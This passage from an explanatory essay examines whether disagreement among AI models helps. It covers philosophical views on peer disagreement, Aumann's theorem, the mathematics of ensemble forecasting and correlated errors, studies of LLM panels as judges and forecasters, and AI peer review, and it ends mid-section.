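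Philosophers haven't settled whether a body of evidence supports exactly one probability, but a panel can be useful either way. Even if the evidence supports only one probability of a flood, nobody can look up the correct number.

### Disagreement between equals

The third premise, that everyone responds rationally, fails whenever somebody misjudges the evidence, but it is hard to know who has. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally familiar with the evidence and equally intelligent, careful and free from bias. On the equal weight view, which Adam Elga and David Christensen defend, someone who finds that a peer disagrees with them should think the peer is as likely to be right as they are.

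Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, supports this with the example of a horse race. Two friends who are equally good at judging finishes see different winners. If each were entitled to be 70 percent confident in their own verdict, then after 100 such disagreements each could expect to have been right in about 70. Elga calls it absurd that each could then conclude, without ever checking a result, that they were the better judge.

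The view allows exceptions. In Christensen's example, two diners split the bill for a modest meal, and one calculates a share of $28 while the other calculates $280. The first diner can reasonably favour $28, because an answer that looks wildly wrong is usually a slip. Elga adds that in disputes about politics or ethics, people tend not to regard their opponents as peers, because they also disagree about many of the related questions that would show who has good judgement.

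Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that if one side has read the evidence correctly, the two sides are not in the same position, and the side that got it right may hold firm. His later paper defends what he calls the total evidence view, on which the original evidence and the opinions of peers both count. Elga's race shows why Kelly's advice is hard to follow, since the person who misread the evidence also feels correct.

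Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Kelly also imagines a world with exactly the same arguments in which everyone happens to favour one box. He argues that a student there has no better reason to choose one box than a student in our world. By the same reasoning, if twenty models give the same view because they learned it from the same texts, their agreement adds little to the case for it.

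Both camps ask what people should do after they compare conclusions, and neither gives a reason to want identical conclusions beforehand. In Elga's race example, the friend's opinion is informative because the friend reached it independently.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

The best-known mathematical result about disagreement seems to leave even less room for it. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

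Suppose two people have the same prior p, and each receives some private information. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities they then give to an event A. The theorem is that q₁ = q₂ if both values are common knowledge.

To prove this, let P be the narrowest set of possibilities that is common knowledge between them. P divides into the different pieces of information that the first person might have received. In each piece, the first person's probability for A is q₁, so the probability of A given P is q₁. The same reasoning for the second person shows that this probability is q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

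Aumann gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. One person tosses it once, sees heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. The other tosses it once, sees tails and says 1/3. Each knows that the other has made a single toss, so each can work out the other's result from their estimate. Both then know of one head and one tail, and revise their estimates to 1/2.

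Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as in this card version of Aumann's second example. Someone draws a card numbered 1 to 4, and two players estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. The first player learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). The second learns only whether it is the 4. The card is a 1, so the first player's probability is 1/2, and the second's is 1/3 because the card could be 1, 2 or 3. Each can work out the other's probability, but the probabilities are not common knowledge. The second player can't rule out a 3, and if the card were a 3, the first player wouldn't know the second's probability.

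Now the players announce their numbers in turn. When the second player says 1/3, everyone learns that the card is not the 4. The first player repeats 1/2. If the card were high, the first player would have said 0 this time, so the second player rules out the 3 and also moves to 1/2.

Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for a panel of AI systems:

- **Common priors.** Models with different training may start from different assumptions. Kelly points out that assuming common priors amounts to assuming that people already agree on what any evidence would show, so the theorem doesn't apply to peers who read the same evidence differently.
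- **Common knowledge.** Models that answer separately never see one another's answers.
- **Bayesian updating.** The theorem describes people who revise their probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule. A model whose answer changes when the user rewords the question isn't doing this.

Several runs of one model come closest to having common priors. But when they are given identical prompts, they have no private information to exchange, and the remaining variation comes from sampling. Unlike Aumann's players, who agree because they have combined what each of them knew, models that agree before any exchange may have combined no information.

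### When a group should divide its work

A group can also gain from variety in what its members do, even when they all hold the same beliefs. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this argument about science in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose ten laboratories want a vaccine, and exactly one of two approaches can work. Everyone agrees that the first has a 70 percent chance of being the right one. If n laboratories pursue the right approach, they succeed with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so each additional laboratory helps less than the one before.

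With all ten on the first approach, the chance of a vaccine is just under 70 percent. If n of them take the first approach and the rest take the second, it is

0.7(1 − 0.5ⁿ) + 0.3(1 − 0.5¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

which is highest at n = 6, where it reaches 97 percent. Four laboratories should therefore work on an approach that they themselves think will probably fail.

Kitcher suggested that selfish motives could produce a good division of laboratories between approaches. If those on the successful approach share a prize equally, laboratories will leave a crowded approach when their expected share is larger elsewhere. In this example they settle at seven and three, with a 96 percent chance of success. AI systems that each recommend the most promising approach have no such incentive to spread out, but a research manager could assign some of them to the other approach even if none of them recommends it.

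Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) shows how a community can abandon a good idea too early. One of its examples is the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, which most researchers dropped after a large 1954 study failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

In Zollman's model, each scientist starts with an estimate of how well two treatments work. In every round, each one tries whichever treatment looks better, sees the results along with those of some colleagues, and updates both estimates. If everyone sees all the results, unlucky early ones can lead the whole community to abandon the better treatment, and then no new data can correct the mistake. If scientists sit in a ring and see only their neighbours' results, misleading results spread more slowly, and someone is more likely to keep testing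 the better treatment. The ring finds the better treatment more often, though it takes longer. The diversity of opinion has to last long enough for scientists to collect the evidence, and then end. Strong initial opinions can also help preserve it, but a sparse network of stubborn scientists may stay divided for too long.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the parameters of a closely related model and found that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, where the problem is hard because there are few scientists, little data in each round and two treatments that work almost equally well. Otherwise, full communication is about as accurate and much faster. The result weakens any general advice to keep researchers or AI systems apart. Separation would also do little for near-identical models, because they would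 probably all pick the same treatment in the first round.

*Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), by Lu Hong and Scott Page, describes a simulation in which groups of randomly chosen solvers did better than groups of the best individual solvers. The solvers search a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value up to 100. Each solver has three step sizes between 1 and 12. It checks the points those distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps helps. In a group, each solver continues from where the last one stopped. Groups of the ten best individual solvers reached an average value of about 92.6, while groups of ten random solvers reached 94.5. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes and got stuck in the same places.

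Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found a gap in the proof and argued that the repaired theorem is trivial. The theorem assumes that whenever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can make progress. A large enough random group will then contain all the solvers it needs, while the group of top performers is in effect many copies of one imperfect solver. She also argued that the simulation shows the benefit of randomness, not diversity.

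The random values also matter, because neighbouring points are unrelated and a solver's success on one ring doesn't carry over to the next. When Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) made the landscape smoother in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, skill carried over between problems, and groups of the best solvers could beat random groups. Hong and Page's simulation still shows how able solvers can fail together, but it gives no reason to expect a random panel of models to beat a panel of the strongest ones on ordinary problems.

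### The case against variation

Variation can also be unjust. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) collects evidence of how much professionals differ when they judge the same case. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters' quotes for the same customer to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent. In an older study, 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average.

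The book uses "noise" for all unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same, which covers more than Ed's changes of mind. One judge may always be severe because she believes long sentences deter crime, while a colleague is lenient because he believes in rehabilitation. Both could pass the three questions about repetition, reasons and corrected facts. Their disagreement is principled, but it is still unfair to the defendant who gets the longer sentence, because people in similar cases should be treated alike.

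Kahneman and his co-authors accept that variation is useful when people are competing, inventing or looking for new ideas. They object to it in a system that is supposed to give consistent judgments. Pure noise has none of the benefits of principled disagreement. Random variation doesn't make an average more accurate, and an author gains nothing when a paper's acceptance depends on who happened to review it.

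The same disagreement can be fair or unfair depending on how an institution uses it. Suppose a bank has five credit models that weigh income, savings and past debts in different but reasonable ways. If it sends each applicant to one model at random, two people with identical finances can get different decisions. If instead all five models assess every applicant and the bank combines their scores by a fixed rule, those two people get the same decision. The bank can also use a wide spread of scores to identify applications that need a closer look.

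## Forecasting and other pooled judgements

A finance ministry that asks ten economists for the chance of a recession wants ten separate estimates that it can combine into one. Disagreement is useful here only among the individual estimates. If the economists agree on a figure before anyone writes one down, the ministry has little to combine. If the ministry passes on all ten figures, each department can pick the one it likes. Statisticians call a group whose answers are combined into one an ensemble, whether its members are people or models. For a plain average, they can calculate exactly how much the group gains from disagreement.

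### Why an average can beat its members

Forecasters often score a probability p by its squared error, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average squared error over many questions is the Brier score. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

In 1994 Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby, who were studying groups of neural networks, published an identity that Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply to forecasts by language models. If n members give forecasts p₁ to pₙ, and p̄ is their average, then

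(p̄ − y)² = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − y)² − (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their spread. Each member's error, pᵢ − y, is the sum of (pᵢ − p̄) and (p̄ − y). When this sum is squared and averaged over the members, the cross term, 2(pᵢ − p̄)(p̄ − y), averages to zero because the members' differences from their own average cancel out. The remaining terms are the spread and the ensemble's squared error, which together equal the members' average squared error.

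Suppose three forecasters give an event chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.16, which average 0.11. The average forecast is 0.7, and the squared distances from it are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, so the spread, which is their average, is 0.02. The ensemble's squared error is 0.11 − 0.02, or 0.09. Three copies of a forecaster who says 0.7 also get 0.09, with no spread. The mixed group does no better than the copies because its members' average error is 0.02 higher, which cancels the benefit of their spread. Spread improves the ensemble only when it is larger than the increase in average error that comes with it.

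Making copies disagree at random therefore doesn't improve the ensemble. Adding an independent random amount with mean zero and variance s² to each of the three copies of 0.7 raises the members' average squared error by s² in expectation. It raises the spread by only two thirds of that, because the random amounts also move the average, so the ensemble's expected squared error rises by s²/3. Averaging does help when a model is already noisy. If its answers to one question vary between 0.6 and 0.8, the average of several runs will be close to its usual 0.7, but any error in 0.7 will remain.

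Douven (2026) points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the identity holds for any set of numbers, so it can't show that making a group more diverse would make it more accurate. Douven also cites forecasting data in which group errors were larger when forecasts were more spread out, as would happen if hard questions caused both. Judging whether a group's differences improve its accuracy requires looking at how its members err over many questions.

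### How many judges a panel is worth

Two judges have a high error correlation if they tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation, r, is 1 when their errors rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose the errors of n judges all have variance σ², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average error is then

σ² [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

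With independent judges it would be σ²/n. The panel therefore does as well as a smaller number of independent judges, which is

nₑ = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey statistics. Three judges with r = 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent ones, and three with r = 0.2 count as about 2.1. Adding more judges never raises the effective number above 1/r, which is 1.3 in the first case and 5 in the second.

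The formula assumes equally accurate judges and a plain average. It also leaves out constant bias. If every judge is 10 points too high on every question, that error doesn't affect the correlation, and averaging doesn't remove it.

### Three models, 568 questions

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, concludes that three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, amount to "a single oracle with noise". Each model gave a probability for 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, but the mean hardly changed when Spiro left out the questions that all three got right with extreme confidence.

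Part of that correlation comes from the questions rather than the models. Two people who know nothing and always say 50 percent are both 50 points too low when an event happens and 50 points too high when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even though neither leans towards yes or no.

The same effect appears, less extremely, among forecasters who know something. Suppose that half of all events happen, and that two forecasters each receive a separate clue that is right 75 percent of the time. The clues err independently. Each forecaster says 75 percent if the clue points to yes and 25 percent if it points to no. Both are well calibrated, meaning that the events they call 75 percent likely happen 75 percent of the time. When an event happens, both forecasts are on average 37.5 percentage points too low, and when it doesn't, both are on average 37.5 points too high. This shared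 pattern alone gives their errors a correlation of 0.75.

In general, two calibrated forecasters whose clues are independent in this way have an error correlation of

r = √(B₁B₂) / V

where B₁ and B₂ are their Brier scores and V is the variance of the outcome, which is q(1 − q) if a share q of the events happen. Spiro's models had Brier scores between 0.161 and 0.183. Three calibrated forecasters with the same scores and independent clues would have a mean correlation of 0.70 if half the events happened, and 0.77 if 35 percent did. The real models weren't well calibrated, so this is only a yardstick, but it shows that a figure of 0.77 can arise without any shared bias.

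The cause makes no difference to someone who takes a plain average, and three such models are still worth about 1.2, but it does affect whether another method would do better. When both forecasters in the example say 75 percent, their independent clues together justify 90 percent, because odds of 3 to 1 multiplied by odds of 3 to 1 are 9 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives a Brier score of 0.150, compared with 0.164 for the plain average and 0.188 for one forecaster alone. If both forecasters had read the same newspaper article, 75 percent would be the right answer and 90 percent would be overconfident. The raw error correlation doesn't distinguish these two situations. A better test correlates the forecasts separately among events that happened and events that didn't, which gives zero when the clues are independent.

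Spiro has direct evidence that the models share a bias. On average, each of the three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. Averaging their estimates still leaves an overestimate of about 11 points, though a user who knows about the bias can correct for it.

The comparison with people is weaker. Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and calls it three to five times higher. The human range comes from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues, and Spiro did not measure it on these questions. A range that low also looks implausible for these questions. By the formula above, calibrated people with independent clues would need Brier scores of 0.075 or better to have a correlation as low as 0.3. The combined forecast of the whole Metaculus community scored 0.084, so typical individuals would have had to beat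 the combined forecast. The two figures do not measure the same thing, so the ratio between them means little.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but mostly because both moved towards the truth. After controlling for that, Spiro detected no influence. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so people elsewhere may defer to models more.

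### Matching mistakes

Multiple-choice questions give a cleaner test because two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models across two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

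Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A user who picks a panel from the top of a leaderboard may therefore be choosing the models most likely to make the same mistakes.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are tempting to everybody, and Kim and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Errors in the answer key could also exaggerate the pattern among strong models. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count both as mistaken.

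Shared mistakes limit how much a majority vote can improve accuracy. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. With nine independent voters who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 90 percent of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested majority voting with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The best model alone got 71.8 percent right and the panel got 72.0 percent, while independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent.

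On Kohli's two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent voters who all agreed would almost always have been right.

Kohli correlated hits and misses rather than signed errors, which avoids the problem with Spiro's figure. On this measure, the two forecasters with separate clues have a correlation of zero, while the nine models averaged 0.39. Some questions are harder for everyone, but by Kohli's estimate, this explains at most a third of the panel's shortfall. A "mistake" here means an answer that differs from what most people said, so when nine models side with the minority on a sentence that divided the 100 people, they may share a defensible reading rather than an error.

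Two other teams applied the same formula to different tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online products, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used ten open-weight models to judge which of two replies was better.

| Panel | Judges | Mean correlation | Effective number | Most it could reach (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
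| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

In *SynthAVE*, judges built on the same family of models had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so a judge from a new family added more than a judge with a new prompt. The panel did better than each of its members despite its low effective number. A panel with an effective number of two or three can still be useful, even though most of its judges are redundant.

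The count also depends on what the panel is for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 models the same three tasks that Kohli had used. This larger panel also counted as only about two independent votes on right and wrong answers. They then measured how well the models' votes reproduced how 100 people had split on each item. By that standard, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people.

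### A vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of them, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The paper concludes that majority voting "does not help".

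That is true for someone who already knows which model is best. The 15 models averaged about 75 percent, and the vote beat 11 of them. A lawyer in Bogotá with no benchmark would do better to follow the majority than to pick a model at random. Weaker models outnumbered the four that beat the vote, and each model's vote counted equally, so a vote among the strongest few might have done better.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote fails. The figure is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because each question had four options and 15 random guesses would include at least one right answer 98.7 percent of the time.

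### Judges with the same blind spots

Developers often use one model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. If both models make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those. The judge accepts those 9 wrong answers and rejects the 5 correct answers the weaker model gave to questions the judge got wrong. The weaker model therefore scores 64 instead of 60.

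By contrast, a judge underrates a model more accurate than itself. Suppose the model gets 90 questions right, including 12 that the judge gets wrong, and shares 5 of the judge's wrong answers. Its score is 90 − 12 + 5, or 83. In real data, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

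Goel and colleagues reached related conclusions in 2025 using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probabilities models give to each option. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, the study found that judges favour models similar to themselves and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, the best available judge will tend to make the same mistakes as the models that most need checking.

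Adding judges without allowing for their correlation also makes the results look more certain than they are. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a unanimous verdict from ten judges provides about as much evidence as 3.5 independent verdicts. In repeated samples of 100 pairs of replies, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79 percent of the samples, while a test that treated each pair as a single observation found one in 52 percent.

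### Choosing members for a pool

If accurate models tend to fail together, the best team may not consist of the best individual models. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic examined this by combining five forecasts per question. The forecasts could come from four general models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5) and a smaller open model that the researchers had trained to forecast. All five models could use news gathered in advance. The researchers scored all 101 possible combinations with no more than three forecasts from any one model, using 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament.

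The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The best combination without Grok 4 scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always forecasting 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Grok was only third in accuracy by itself, but its forecasts differed most from those of the other general models. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other.

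The researchers chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, which inflates its score, and they give no margins of error. With 113 questions, a difference of 1.7 points could be largely due to a few lucky answers. The result fits the Krogh and Vedelsby identity, but only a test on new questions would show how much of the chosen team's advantage lasts.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern among their 32 judges. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two models in each. They removed models ranked between 1st and 6th for accuracy and added models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points because the strong models they removed had mostly duplicated the others.

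Douven instead used logistic regression to learn how much weight to give each model. Fifteen models gave probabilities for 254 questions from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The main test used the 94 questions settled after every model had finished training, so that no model could remember the outcomes. A simple average of the models had a Brier score of 0.313, where lower is better. The regression, which learned its weights from the 160 earlier questions, scored 0.241. The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors were more independent of the other models' errors (a correlation of 0.48) and had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.08).

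This is weaker evidence for diversity than it may seem, because always forecasting 50 percent would have scored 0.25, achieving most of the improvement from 0.313 to 0.241 without using the models. The models had no internet access and were too confident about events they knew little about, so any method that moved their forecasts towards 50 percent would have improved the score. The learned weights did have a further benefit, since the combined forecasts were better than the average at ranking true statements above false ones. But the correlation between weight and independence was 0.48 across 15 models, which falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

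Epidemiologists had the same problem without language models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined forecasts from dozens of research groups. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of a set of these groups' models, and attributed it to similar methods and the same few data sources. The combined forecast's error was 66 percent of the error of a simple baseline that assumed no change, compared with 67 percent for the best single model and 87 percent for the median model. The combined forecast was barely more accurate than the best model, but nobody knew at the start which model would be best.

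### Forecasting before conferring

Even members with different information can lose their independence if they see each other's answers too soon. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011). Participants estimated the answer to each factual question five times. Between rounds, some saw the others' estimates, while a control group did not. Estimates converged among those who saw the others' answers, but their collective error didn't fall. They also became more confident, although they had little reason to be.

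If the forecasters in the earlier example, who said 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, each move halfway towards their average, their forecasts become 0.8, 0.65 and 0.65. The average is still 0.7 and the ensemble's squared error is still 0.09, but the spread has fallen from 0.02 to 0.005. An outsider who takes agreement as a sign of reliability will therefore trust the group more. The average can also get worse if the forecasters move unevenly. If the two who said 0.6 speak first and the third loses confidence and says 0.7 instead of 0.9, the average drops to 0.63 and the squared error rises to 0.13.

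The usual precaution is to collect every forecast before any forecaster sees another's. For AI systems, this means having each model give its estimate in a separate conversation. Forecasters should still share evidence, such as a relevant court ruling, because a fact that only one of them knows can improve everyone's forecast.

Seeing other people's forecasts doesn't always ruin a pooled forecast. Traders on Manifold see the current price before they bet, yet the market was about twice as accurate by Brier score as the average of Douven's 15 models. This held even when Douven used market prices from the date when the last model's training data ended. Traders gain little by agreeing with the price, but they can profit by moving it when they know something that others have missed. Language models in a discussion have no such incentive to keep disagreeing with the majority unless someone gives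 them one.

### Parity with professionals

AI forecasting has improved quickly since the models in Spiro's study. Metaculus runs regular tournaments that compare AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Each team's forecasts are pooled, usually by taking the median. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of the best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer of 2026, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

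ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, shows a similar result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, in July 2026 several systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to newer questions.

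Pooling still matters even though AI systems now forecast so well, because their results come largely from pools. The Metaculus bots drew level with the professionals as a team of ten, and the leading system on ForecastBench, built by Cassi AI, combines several models. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the spring 2026 tournament the top bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by around 2. The difference between the top bot and the teams could be due to chance. Adding weak members had a much larger effect. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so a bigger and more varied team did far worse than a selected one.

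Forecasters with equal scores can also make different errors. If two forecasters are equally accurate and have no constant bias, the average of their forecasts has a squared error (1 + r)/2 times as large as either one's, where r is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.75 the squared error is 12.5 percent smaller, and at 0.9 it is 5 percent smaller. When bots were much worse than professionals, mixing them in could easily have made the professionals' forecast worse. When the two groups are equally accurate, combining their forecasts is more attractive, provided that they make different errors, but the tournament scores don't show whether they do.

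Better forecasting will eventually weaken the case for diversity, because some errors are due to chance. If an event has a 70 percent chance given everything that anyone could know, the best possible forecast is 0.7, with an expected squared error of 0.21. Two ideal forecasters would both forecast 0.7, so their errors would be perfectly correlated and combining their forecasts would gain nothing. Rising correlation among forecasting models could therefore mean that they are approaching this limit or that they are developing the same avoidable errors. One check is to choose a varied team of models using one set of questions and test whether its combined forecast still beats its best member's on a new set.

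## Peer review

An editor who sends a manuscript to three reviewers gets a list of criticisms and a verdict from each. It helps when the criticisms differ, because one reviewer may find a problem that the others missed. Disagreement about the verdict is mostly a nuisance, because the editor can make only one decision, and it shouldn't depend on who happened to read the paper.

### Different criticisms and different verdicts

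Human reviewers differ a great deal in both respects. *But the Reviewers Are Making Different Criticisms of My Paper!* (Fiske and Fogg, 1990) found that two reviewers usually had no critical point in common, as *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) notes. If one reviewer questions the sample size and another questions the theory, both can be right, and the author can then fix both problems, though authors may take such differences for carelessness.

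The best-known evidence on verdicts comes from the NeurIPS conference, whose organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees in 2014 and again in 2021. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one committee rejected 49.5 percent of the papers the other accepted in 2014, and 50.6 percent in 2021. At a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions, a committee choosing at random would reject 75 percent of the other's choices, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Some of the split verdicts may have been principled, if one committee cared more about originality and the other about rigour, but much of the rest was noise.

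Committees can also reach different verdicts because reviewers miss flaws. Suppose a paper has one fatal flaw, each reviewer independently has a one in three chance of spotting it, and a committee rejects the paper if any member does. A committee of three misses the flaw 30 percent of the time, so two such committees disagree 42 percent of the time, even though all six reviewers apply the same standards. With six independent reviewers on each committee, they disagree 16 percent of the time. If the three added reviewers always noticed the same things as the first three, the rate of disagreement would stay at 42 percent.

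### How overlap reduces coverage

Critique overlap is the share of one review's criticisms that another review of the same paper also makes. Coverage is the share of a paper's problems that a whole panel finds. If A, B and C are the sets of problems that three reviewers raise, the number of distinct problems is

|A| + |B| + |C| − |A ∩ B| − |A ∩ C| − |B ∩ C| + |A ∩ B ∩ C|

where |A ∩ B| is the number that A and B share. The last term restores the problems that all three raise, which the subtractions would otherwise remove completely. The table applies the formula to three reviewers who make eight criticisms each.

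| Critique overlap of each pair | Problems all three raise | Distinct problems | Added by the third review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 24 | 8 |
| 25% | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| 25% | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 75% | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| 100% | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The two rows at 25 percent differ because in one the reviewers all repeat the same two points, while in the other each pair repeats different ones. Overlap between pairs is therefore only a rough guide to how many different points a panel finds. A long list is worth little if the criticisms are wrong or trivial, so a fair comparison of human and AI panels has to consider quality as well.

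### What 45 scientists thought of the criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers. The others came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could open the supplementary files and code as well as the manuscript. Scientists who worked in the paper's subfield judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

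On average, 60.0 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48.2 percent for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper and 36.2 percent for the one they rated worst. Claude and Gemini scored 53.1 and 50.2 percent, not clearly different from the best humans. The models' criticisms were correct less often than those of the best humans (82 to 86 percent, compared with 92 percent), but the models' correct criticisms tended to be more important. The prompt limited each model to five criticisms per paper, while people could write as many as they liked, so the best human reviewers made about twice as many criticisms that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2 did.

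Twenty-six percent of the AI criticisms matched nothing in any human review of the paper. The scientists judged 82 percent of these correct, nearly the same as for AI criticisms that human reviewers had also made, but less often considered them highly important. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a physics paper's equations with its code and pointed out that readers couldn't tell which of two formulas the team had used. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes so long.

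### Why 3 percent and 26 percent are both right

The researchers counted two criticisms as the same if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. A language model did the matching, and it agreed with human labels on 92.7 percent of 164 test pairs. Of all possible pairs with one criticism from each of two reviewers, about 3 percent matched when both reviewers were human and about 21 percent when both were AI. Yet 25.8 percent of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another human's review.

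The two figures for human reviewers have different denominators. Suppose Ana and Bo each make eight criticisms and share two. Pairing each of Ana's criticisms with each of Bo's gives 64 pairs, and two of them match, which is 3 percent. But two of Ana's eight criticisms appear in Bo's review, which is 25 percent. An author who wants to know how much of Ana's review was redundant needs the second calculation.

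The pair figure also depends on the number of criticisms in each review. If two reviewers make four criticisms each and share one, the critique overlap is still 25 percent, but only one of the 16 possible pairs matches, or 6 percent. The AI reviews contained 4.2 criticisms on average and the human reviews 8.8, so comparing 21 percent with 3 percent exaggerates the difference. Multiplying each pair figure by the average number of criticisms gives a rough correction. An AI criticism has about 0.88 matches in another AI's review (0.209 × 4.2), and a human criticism has about 0.30 in another human's (0.034 × 8.8). By this estimate, AI reviewers repeat one another about three times as much as people do, not six. The limit of five criticisms may explain some of the remaining difference, because reviewers who can name only a few problems will probably choose the most obvious ones.

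### One AI reviewer or several

Adding an AI reviewer to a human panel has a very different effect from replacing the panel with AI. The table shows how much of one human review other reviewers recovered.

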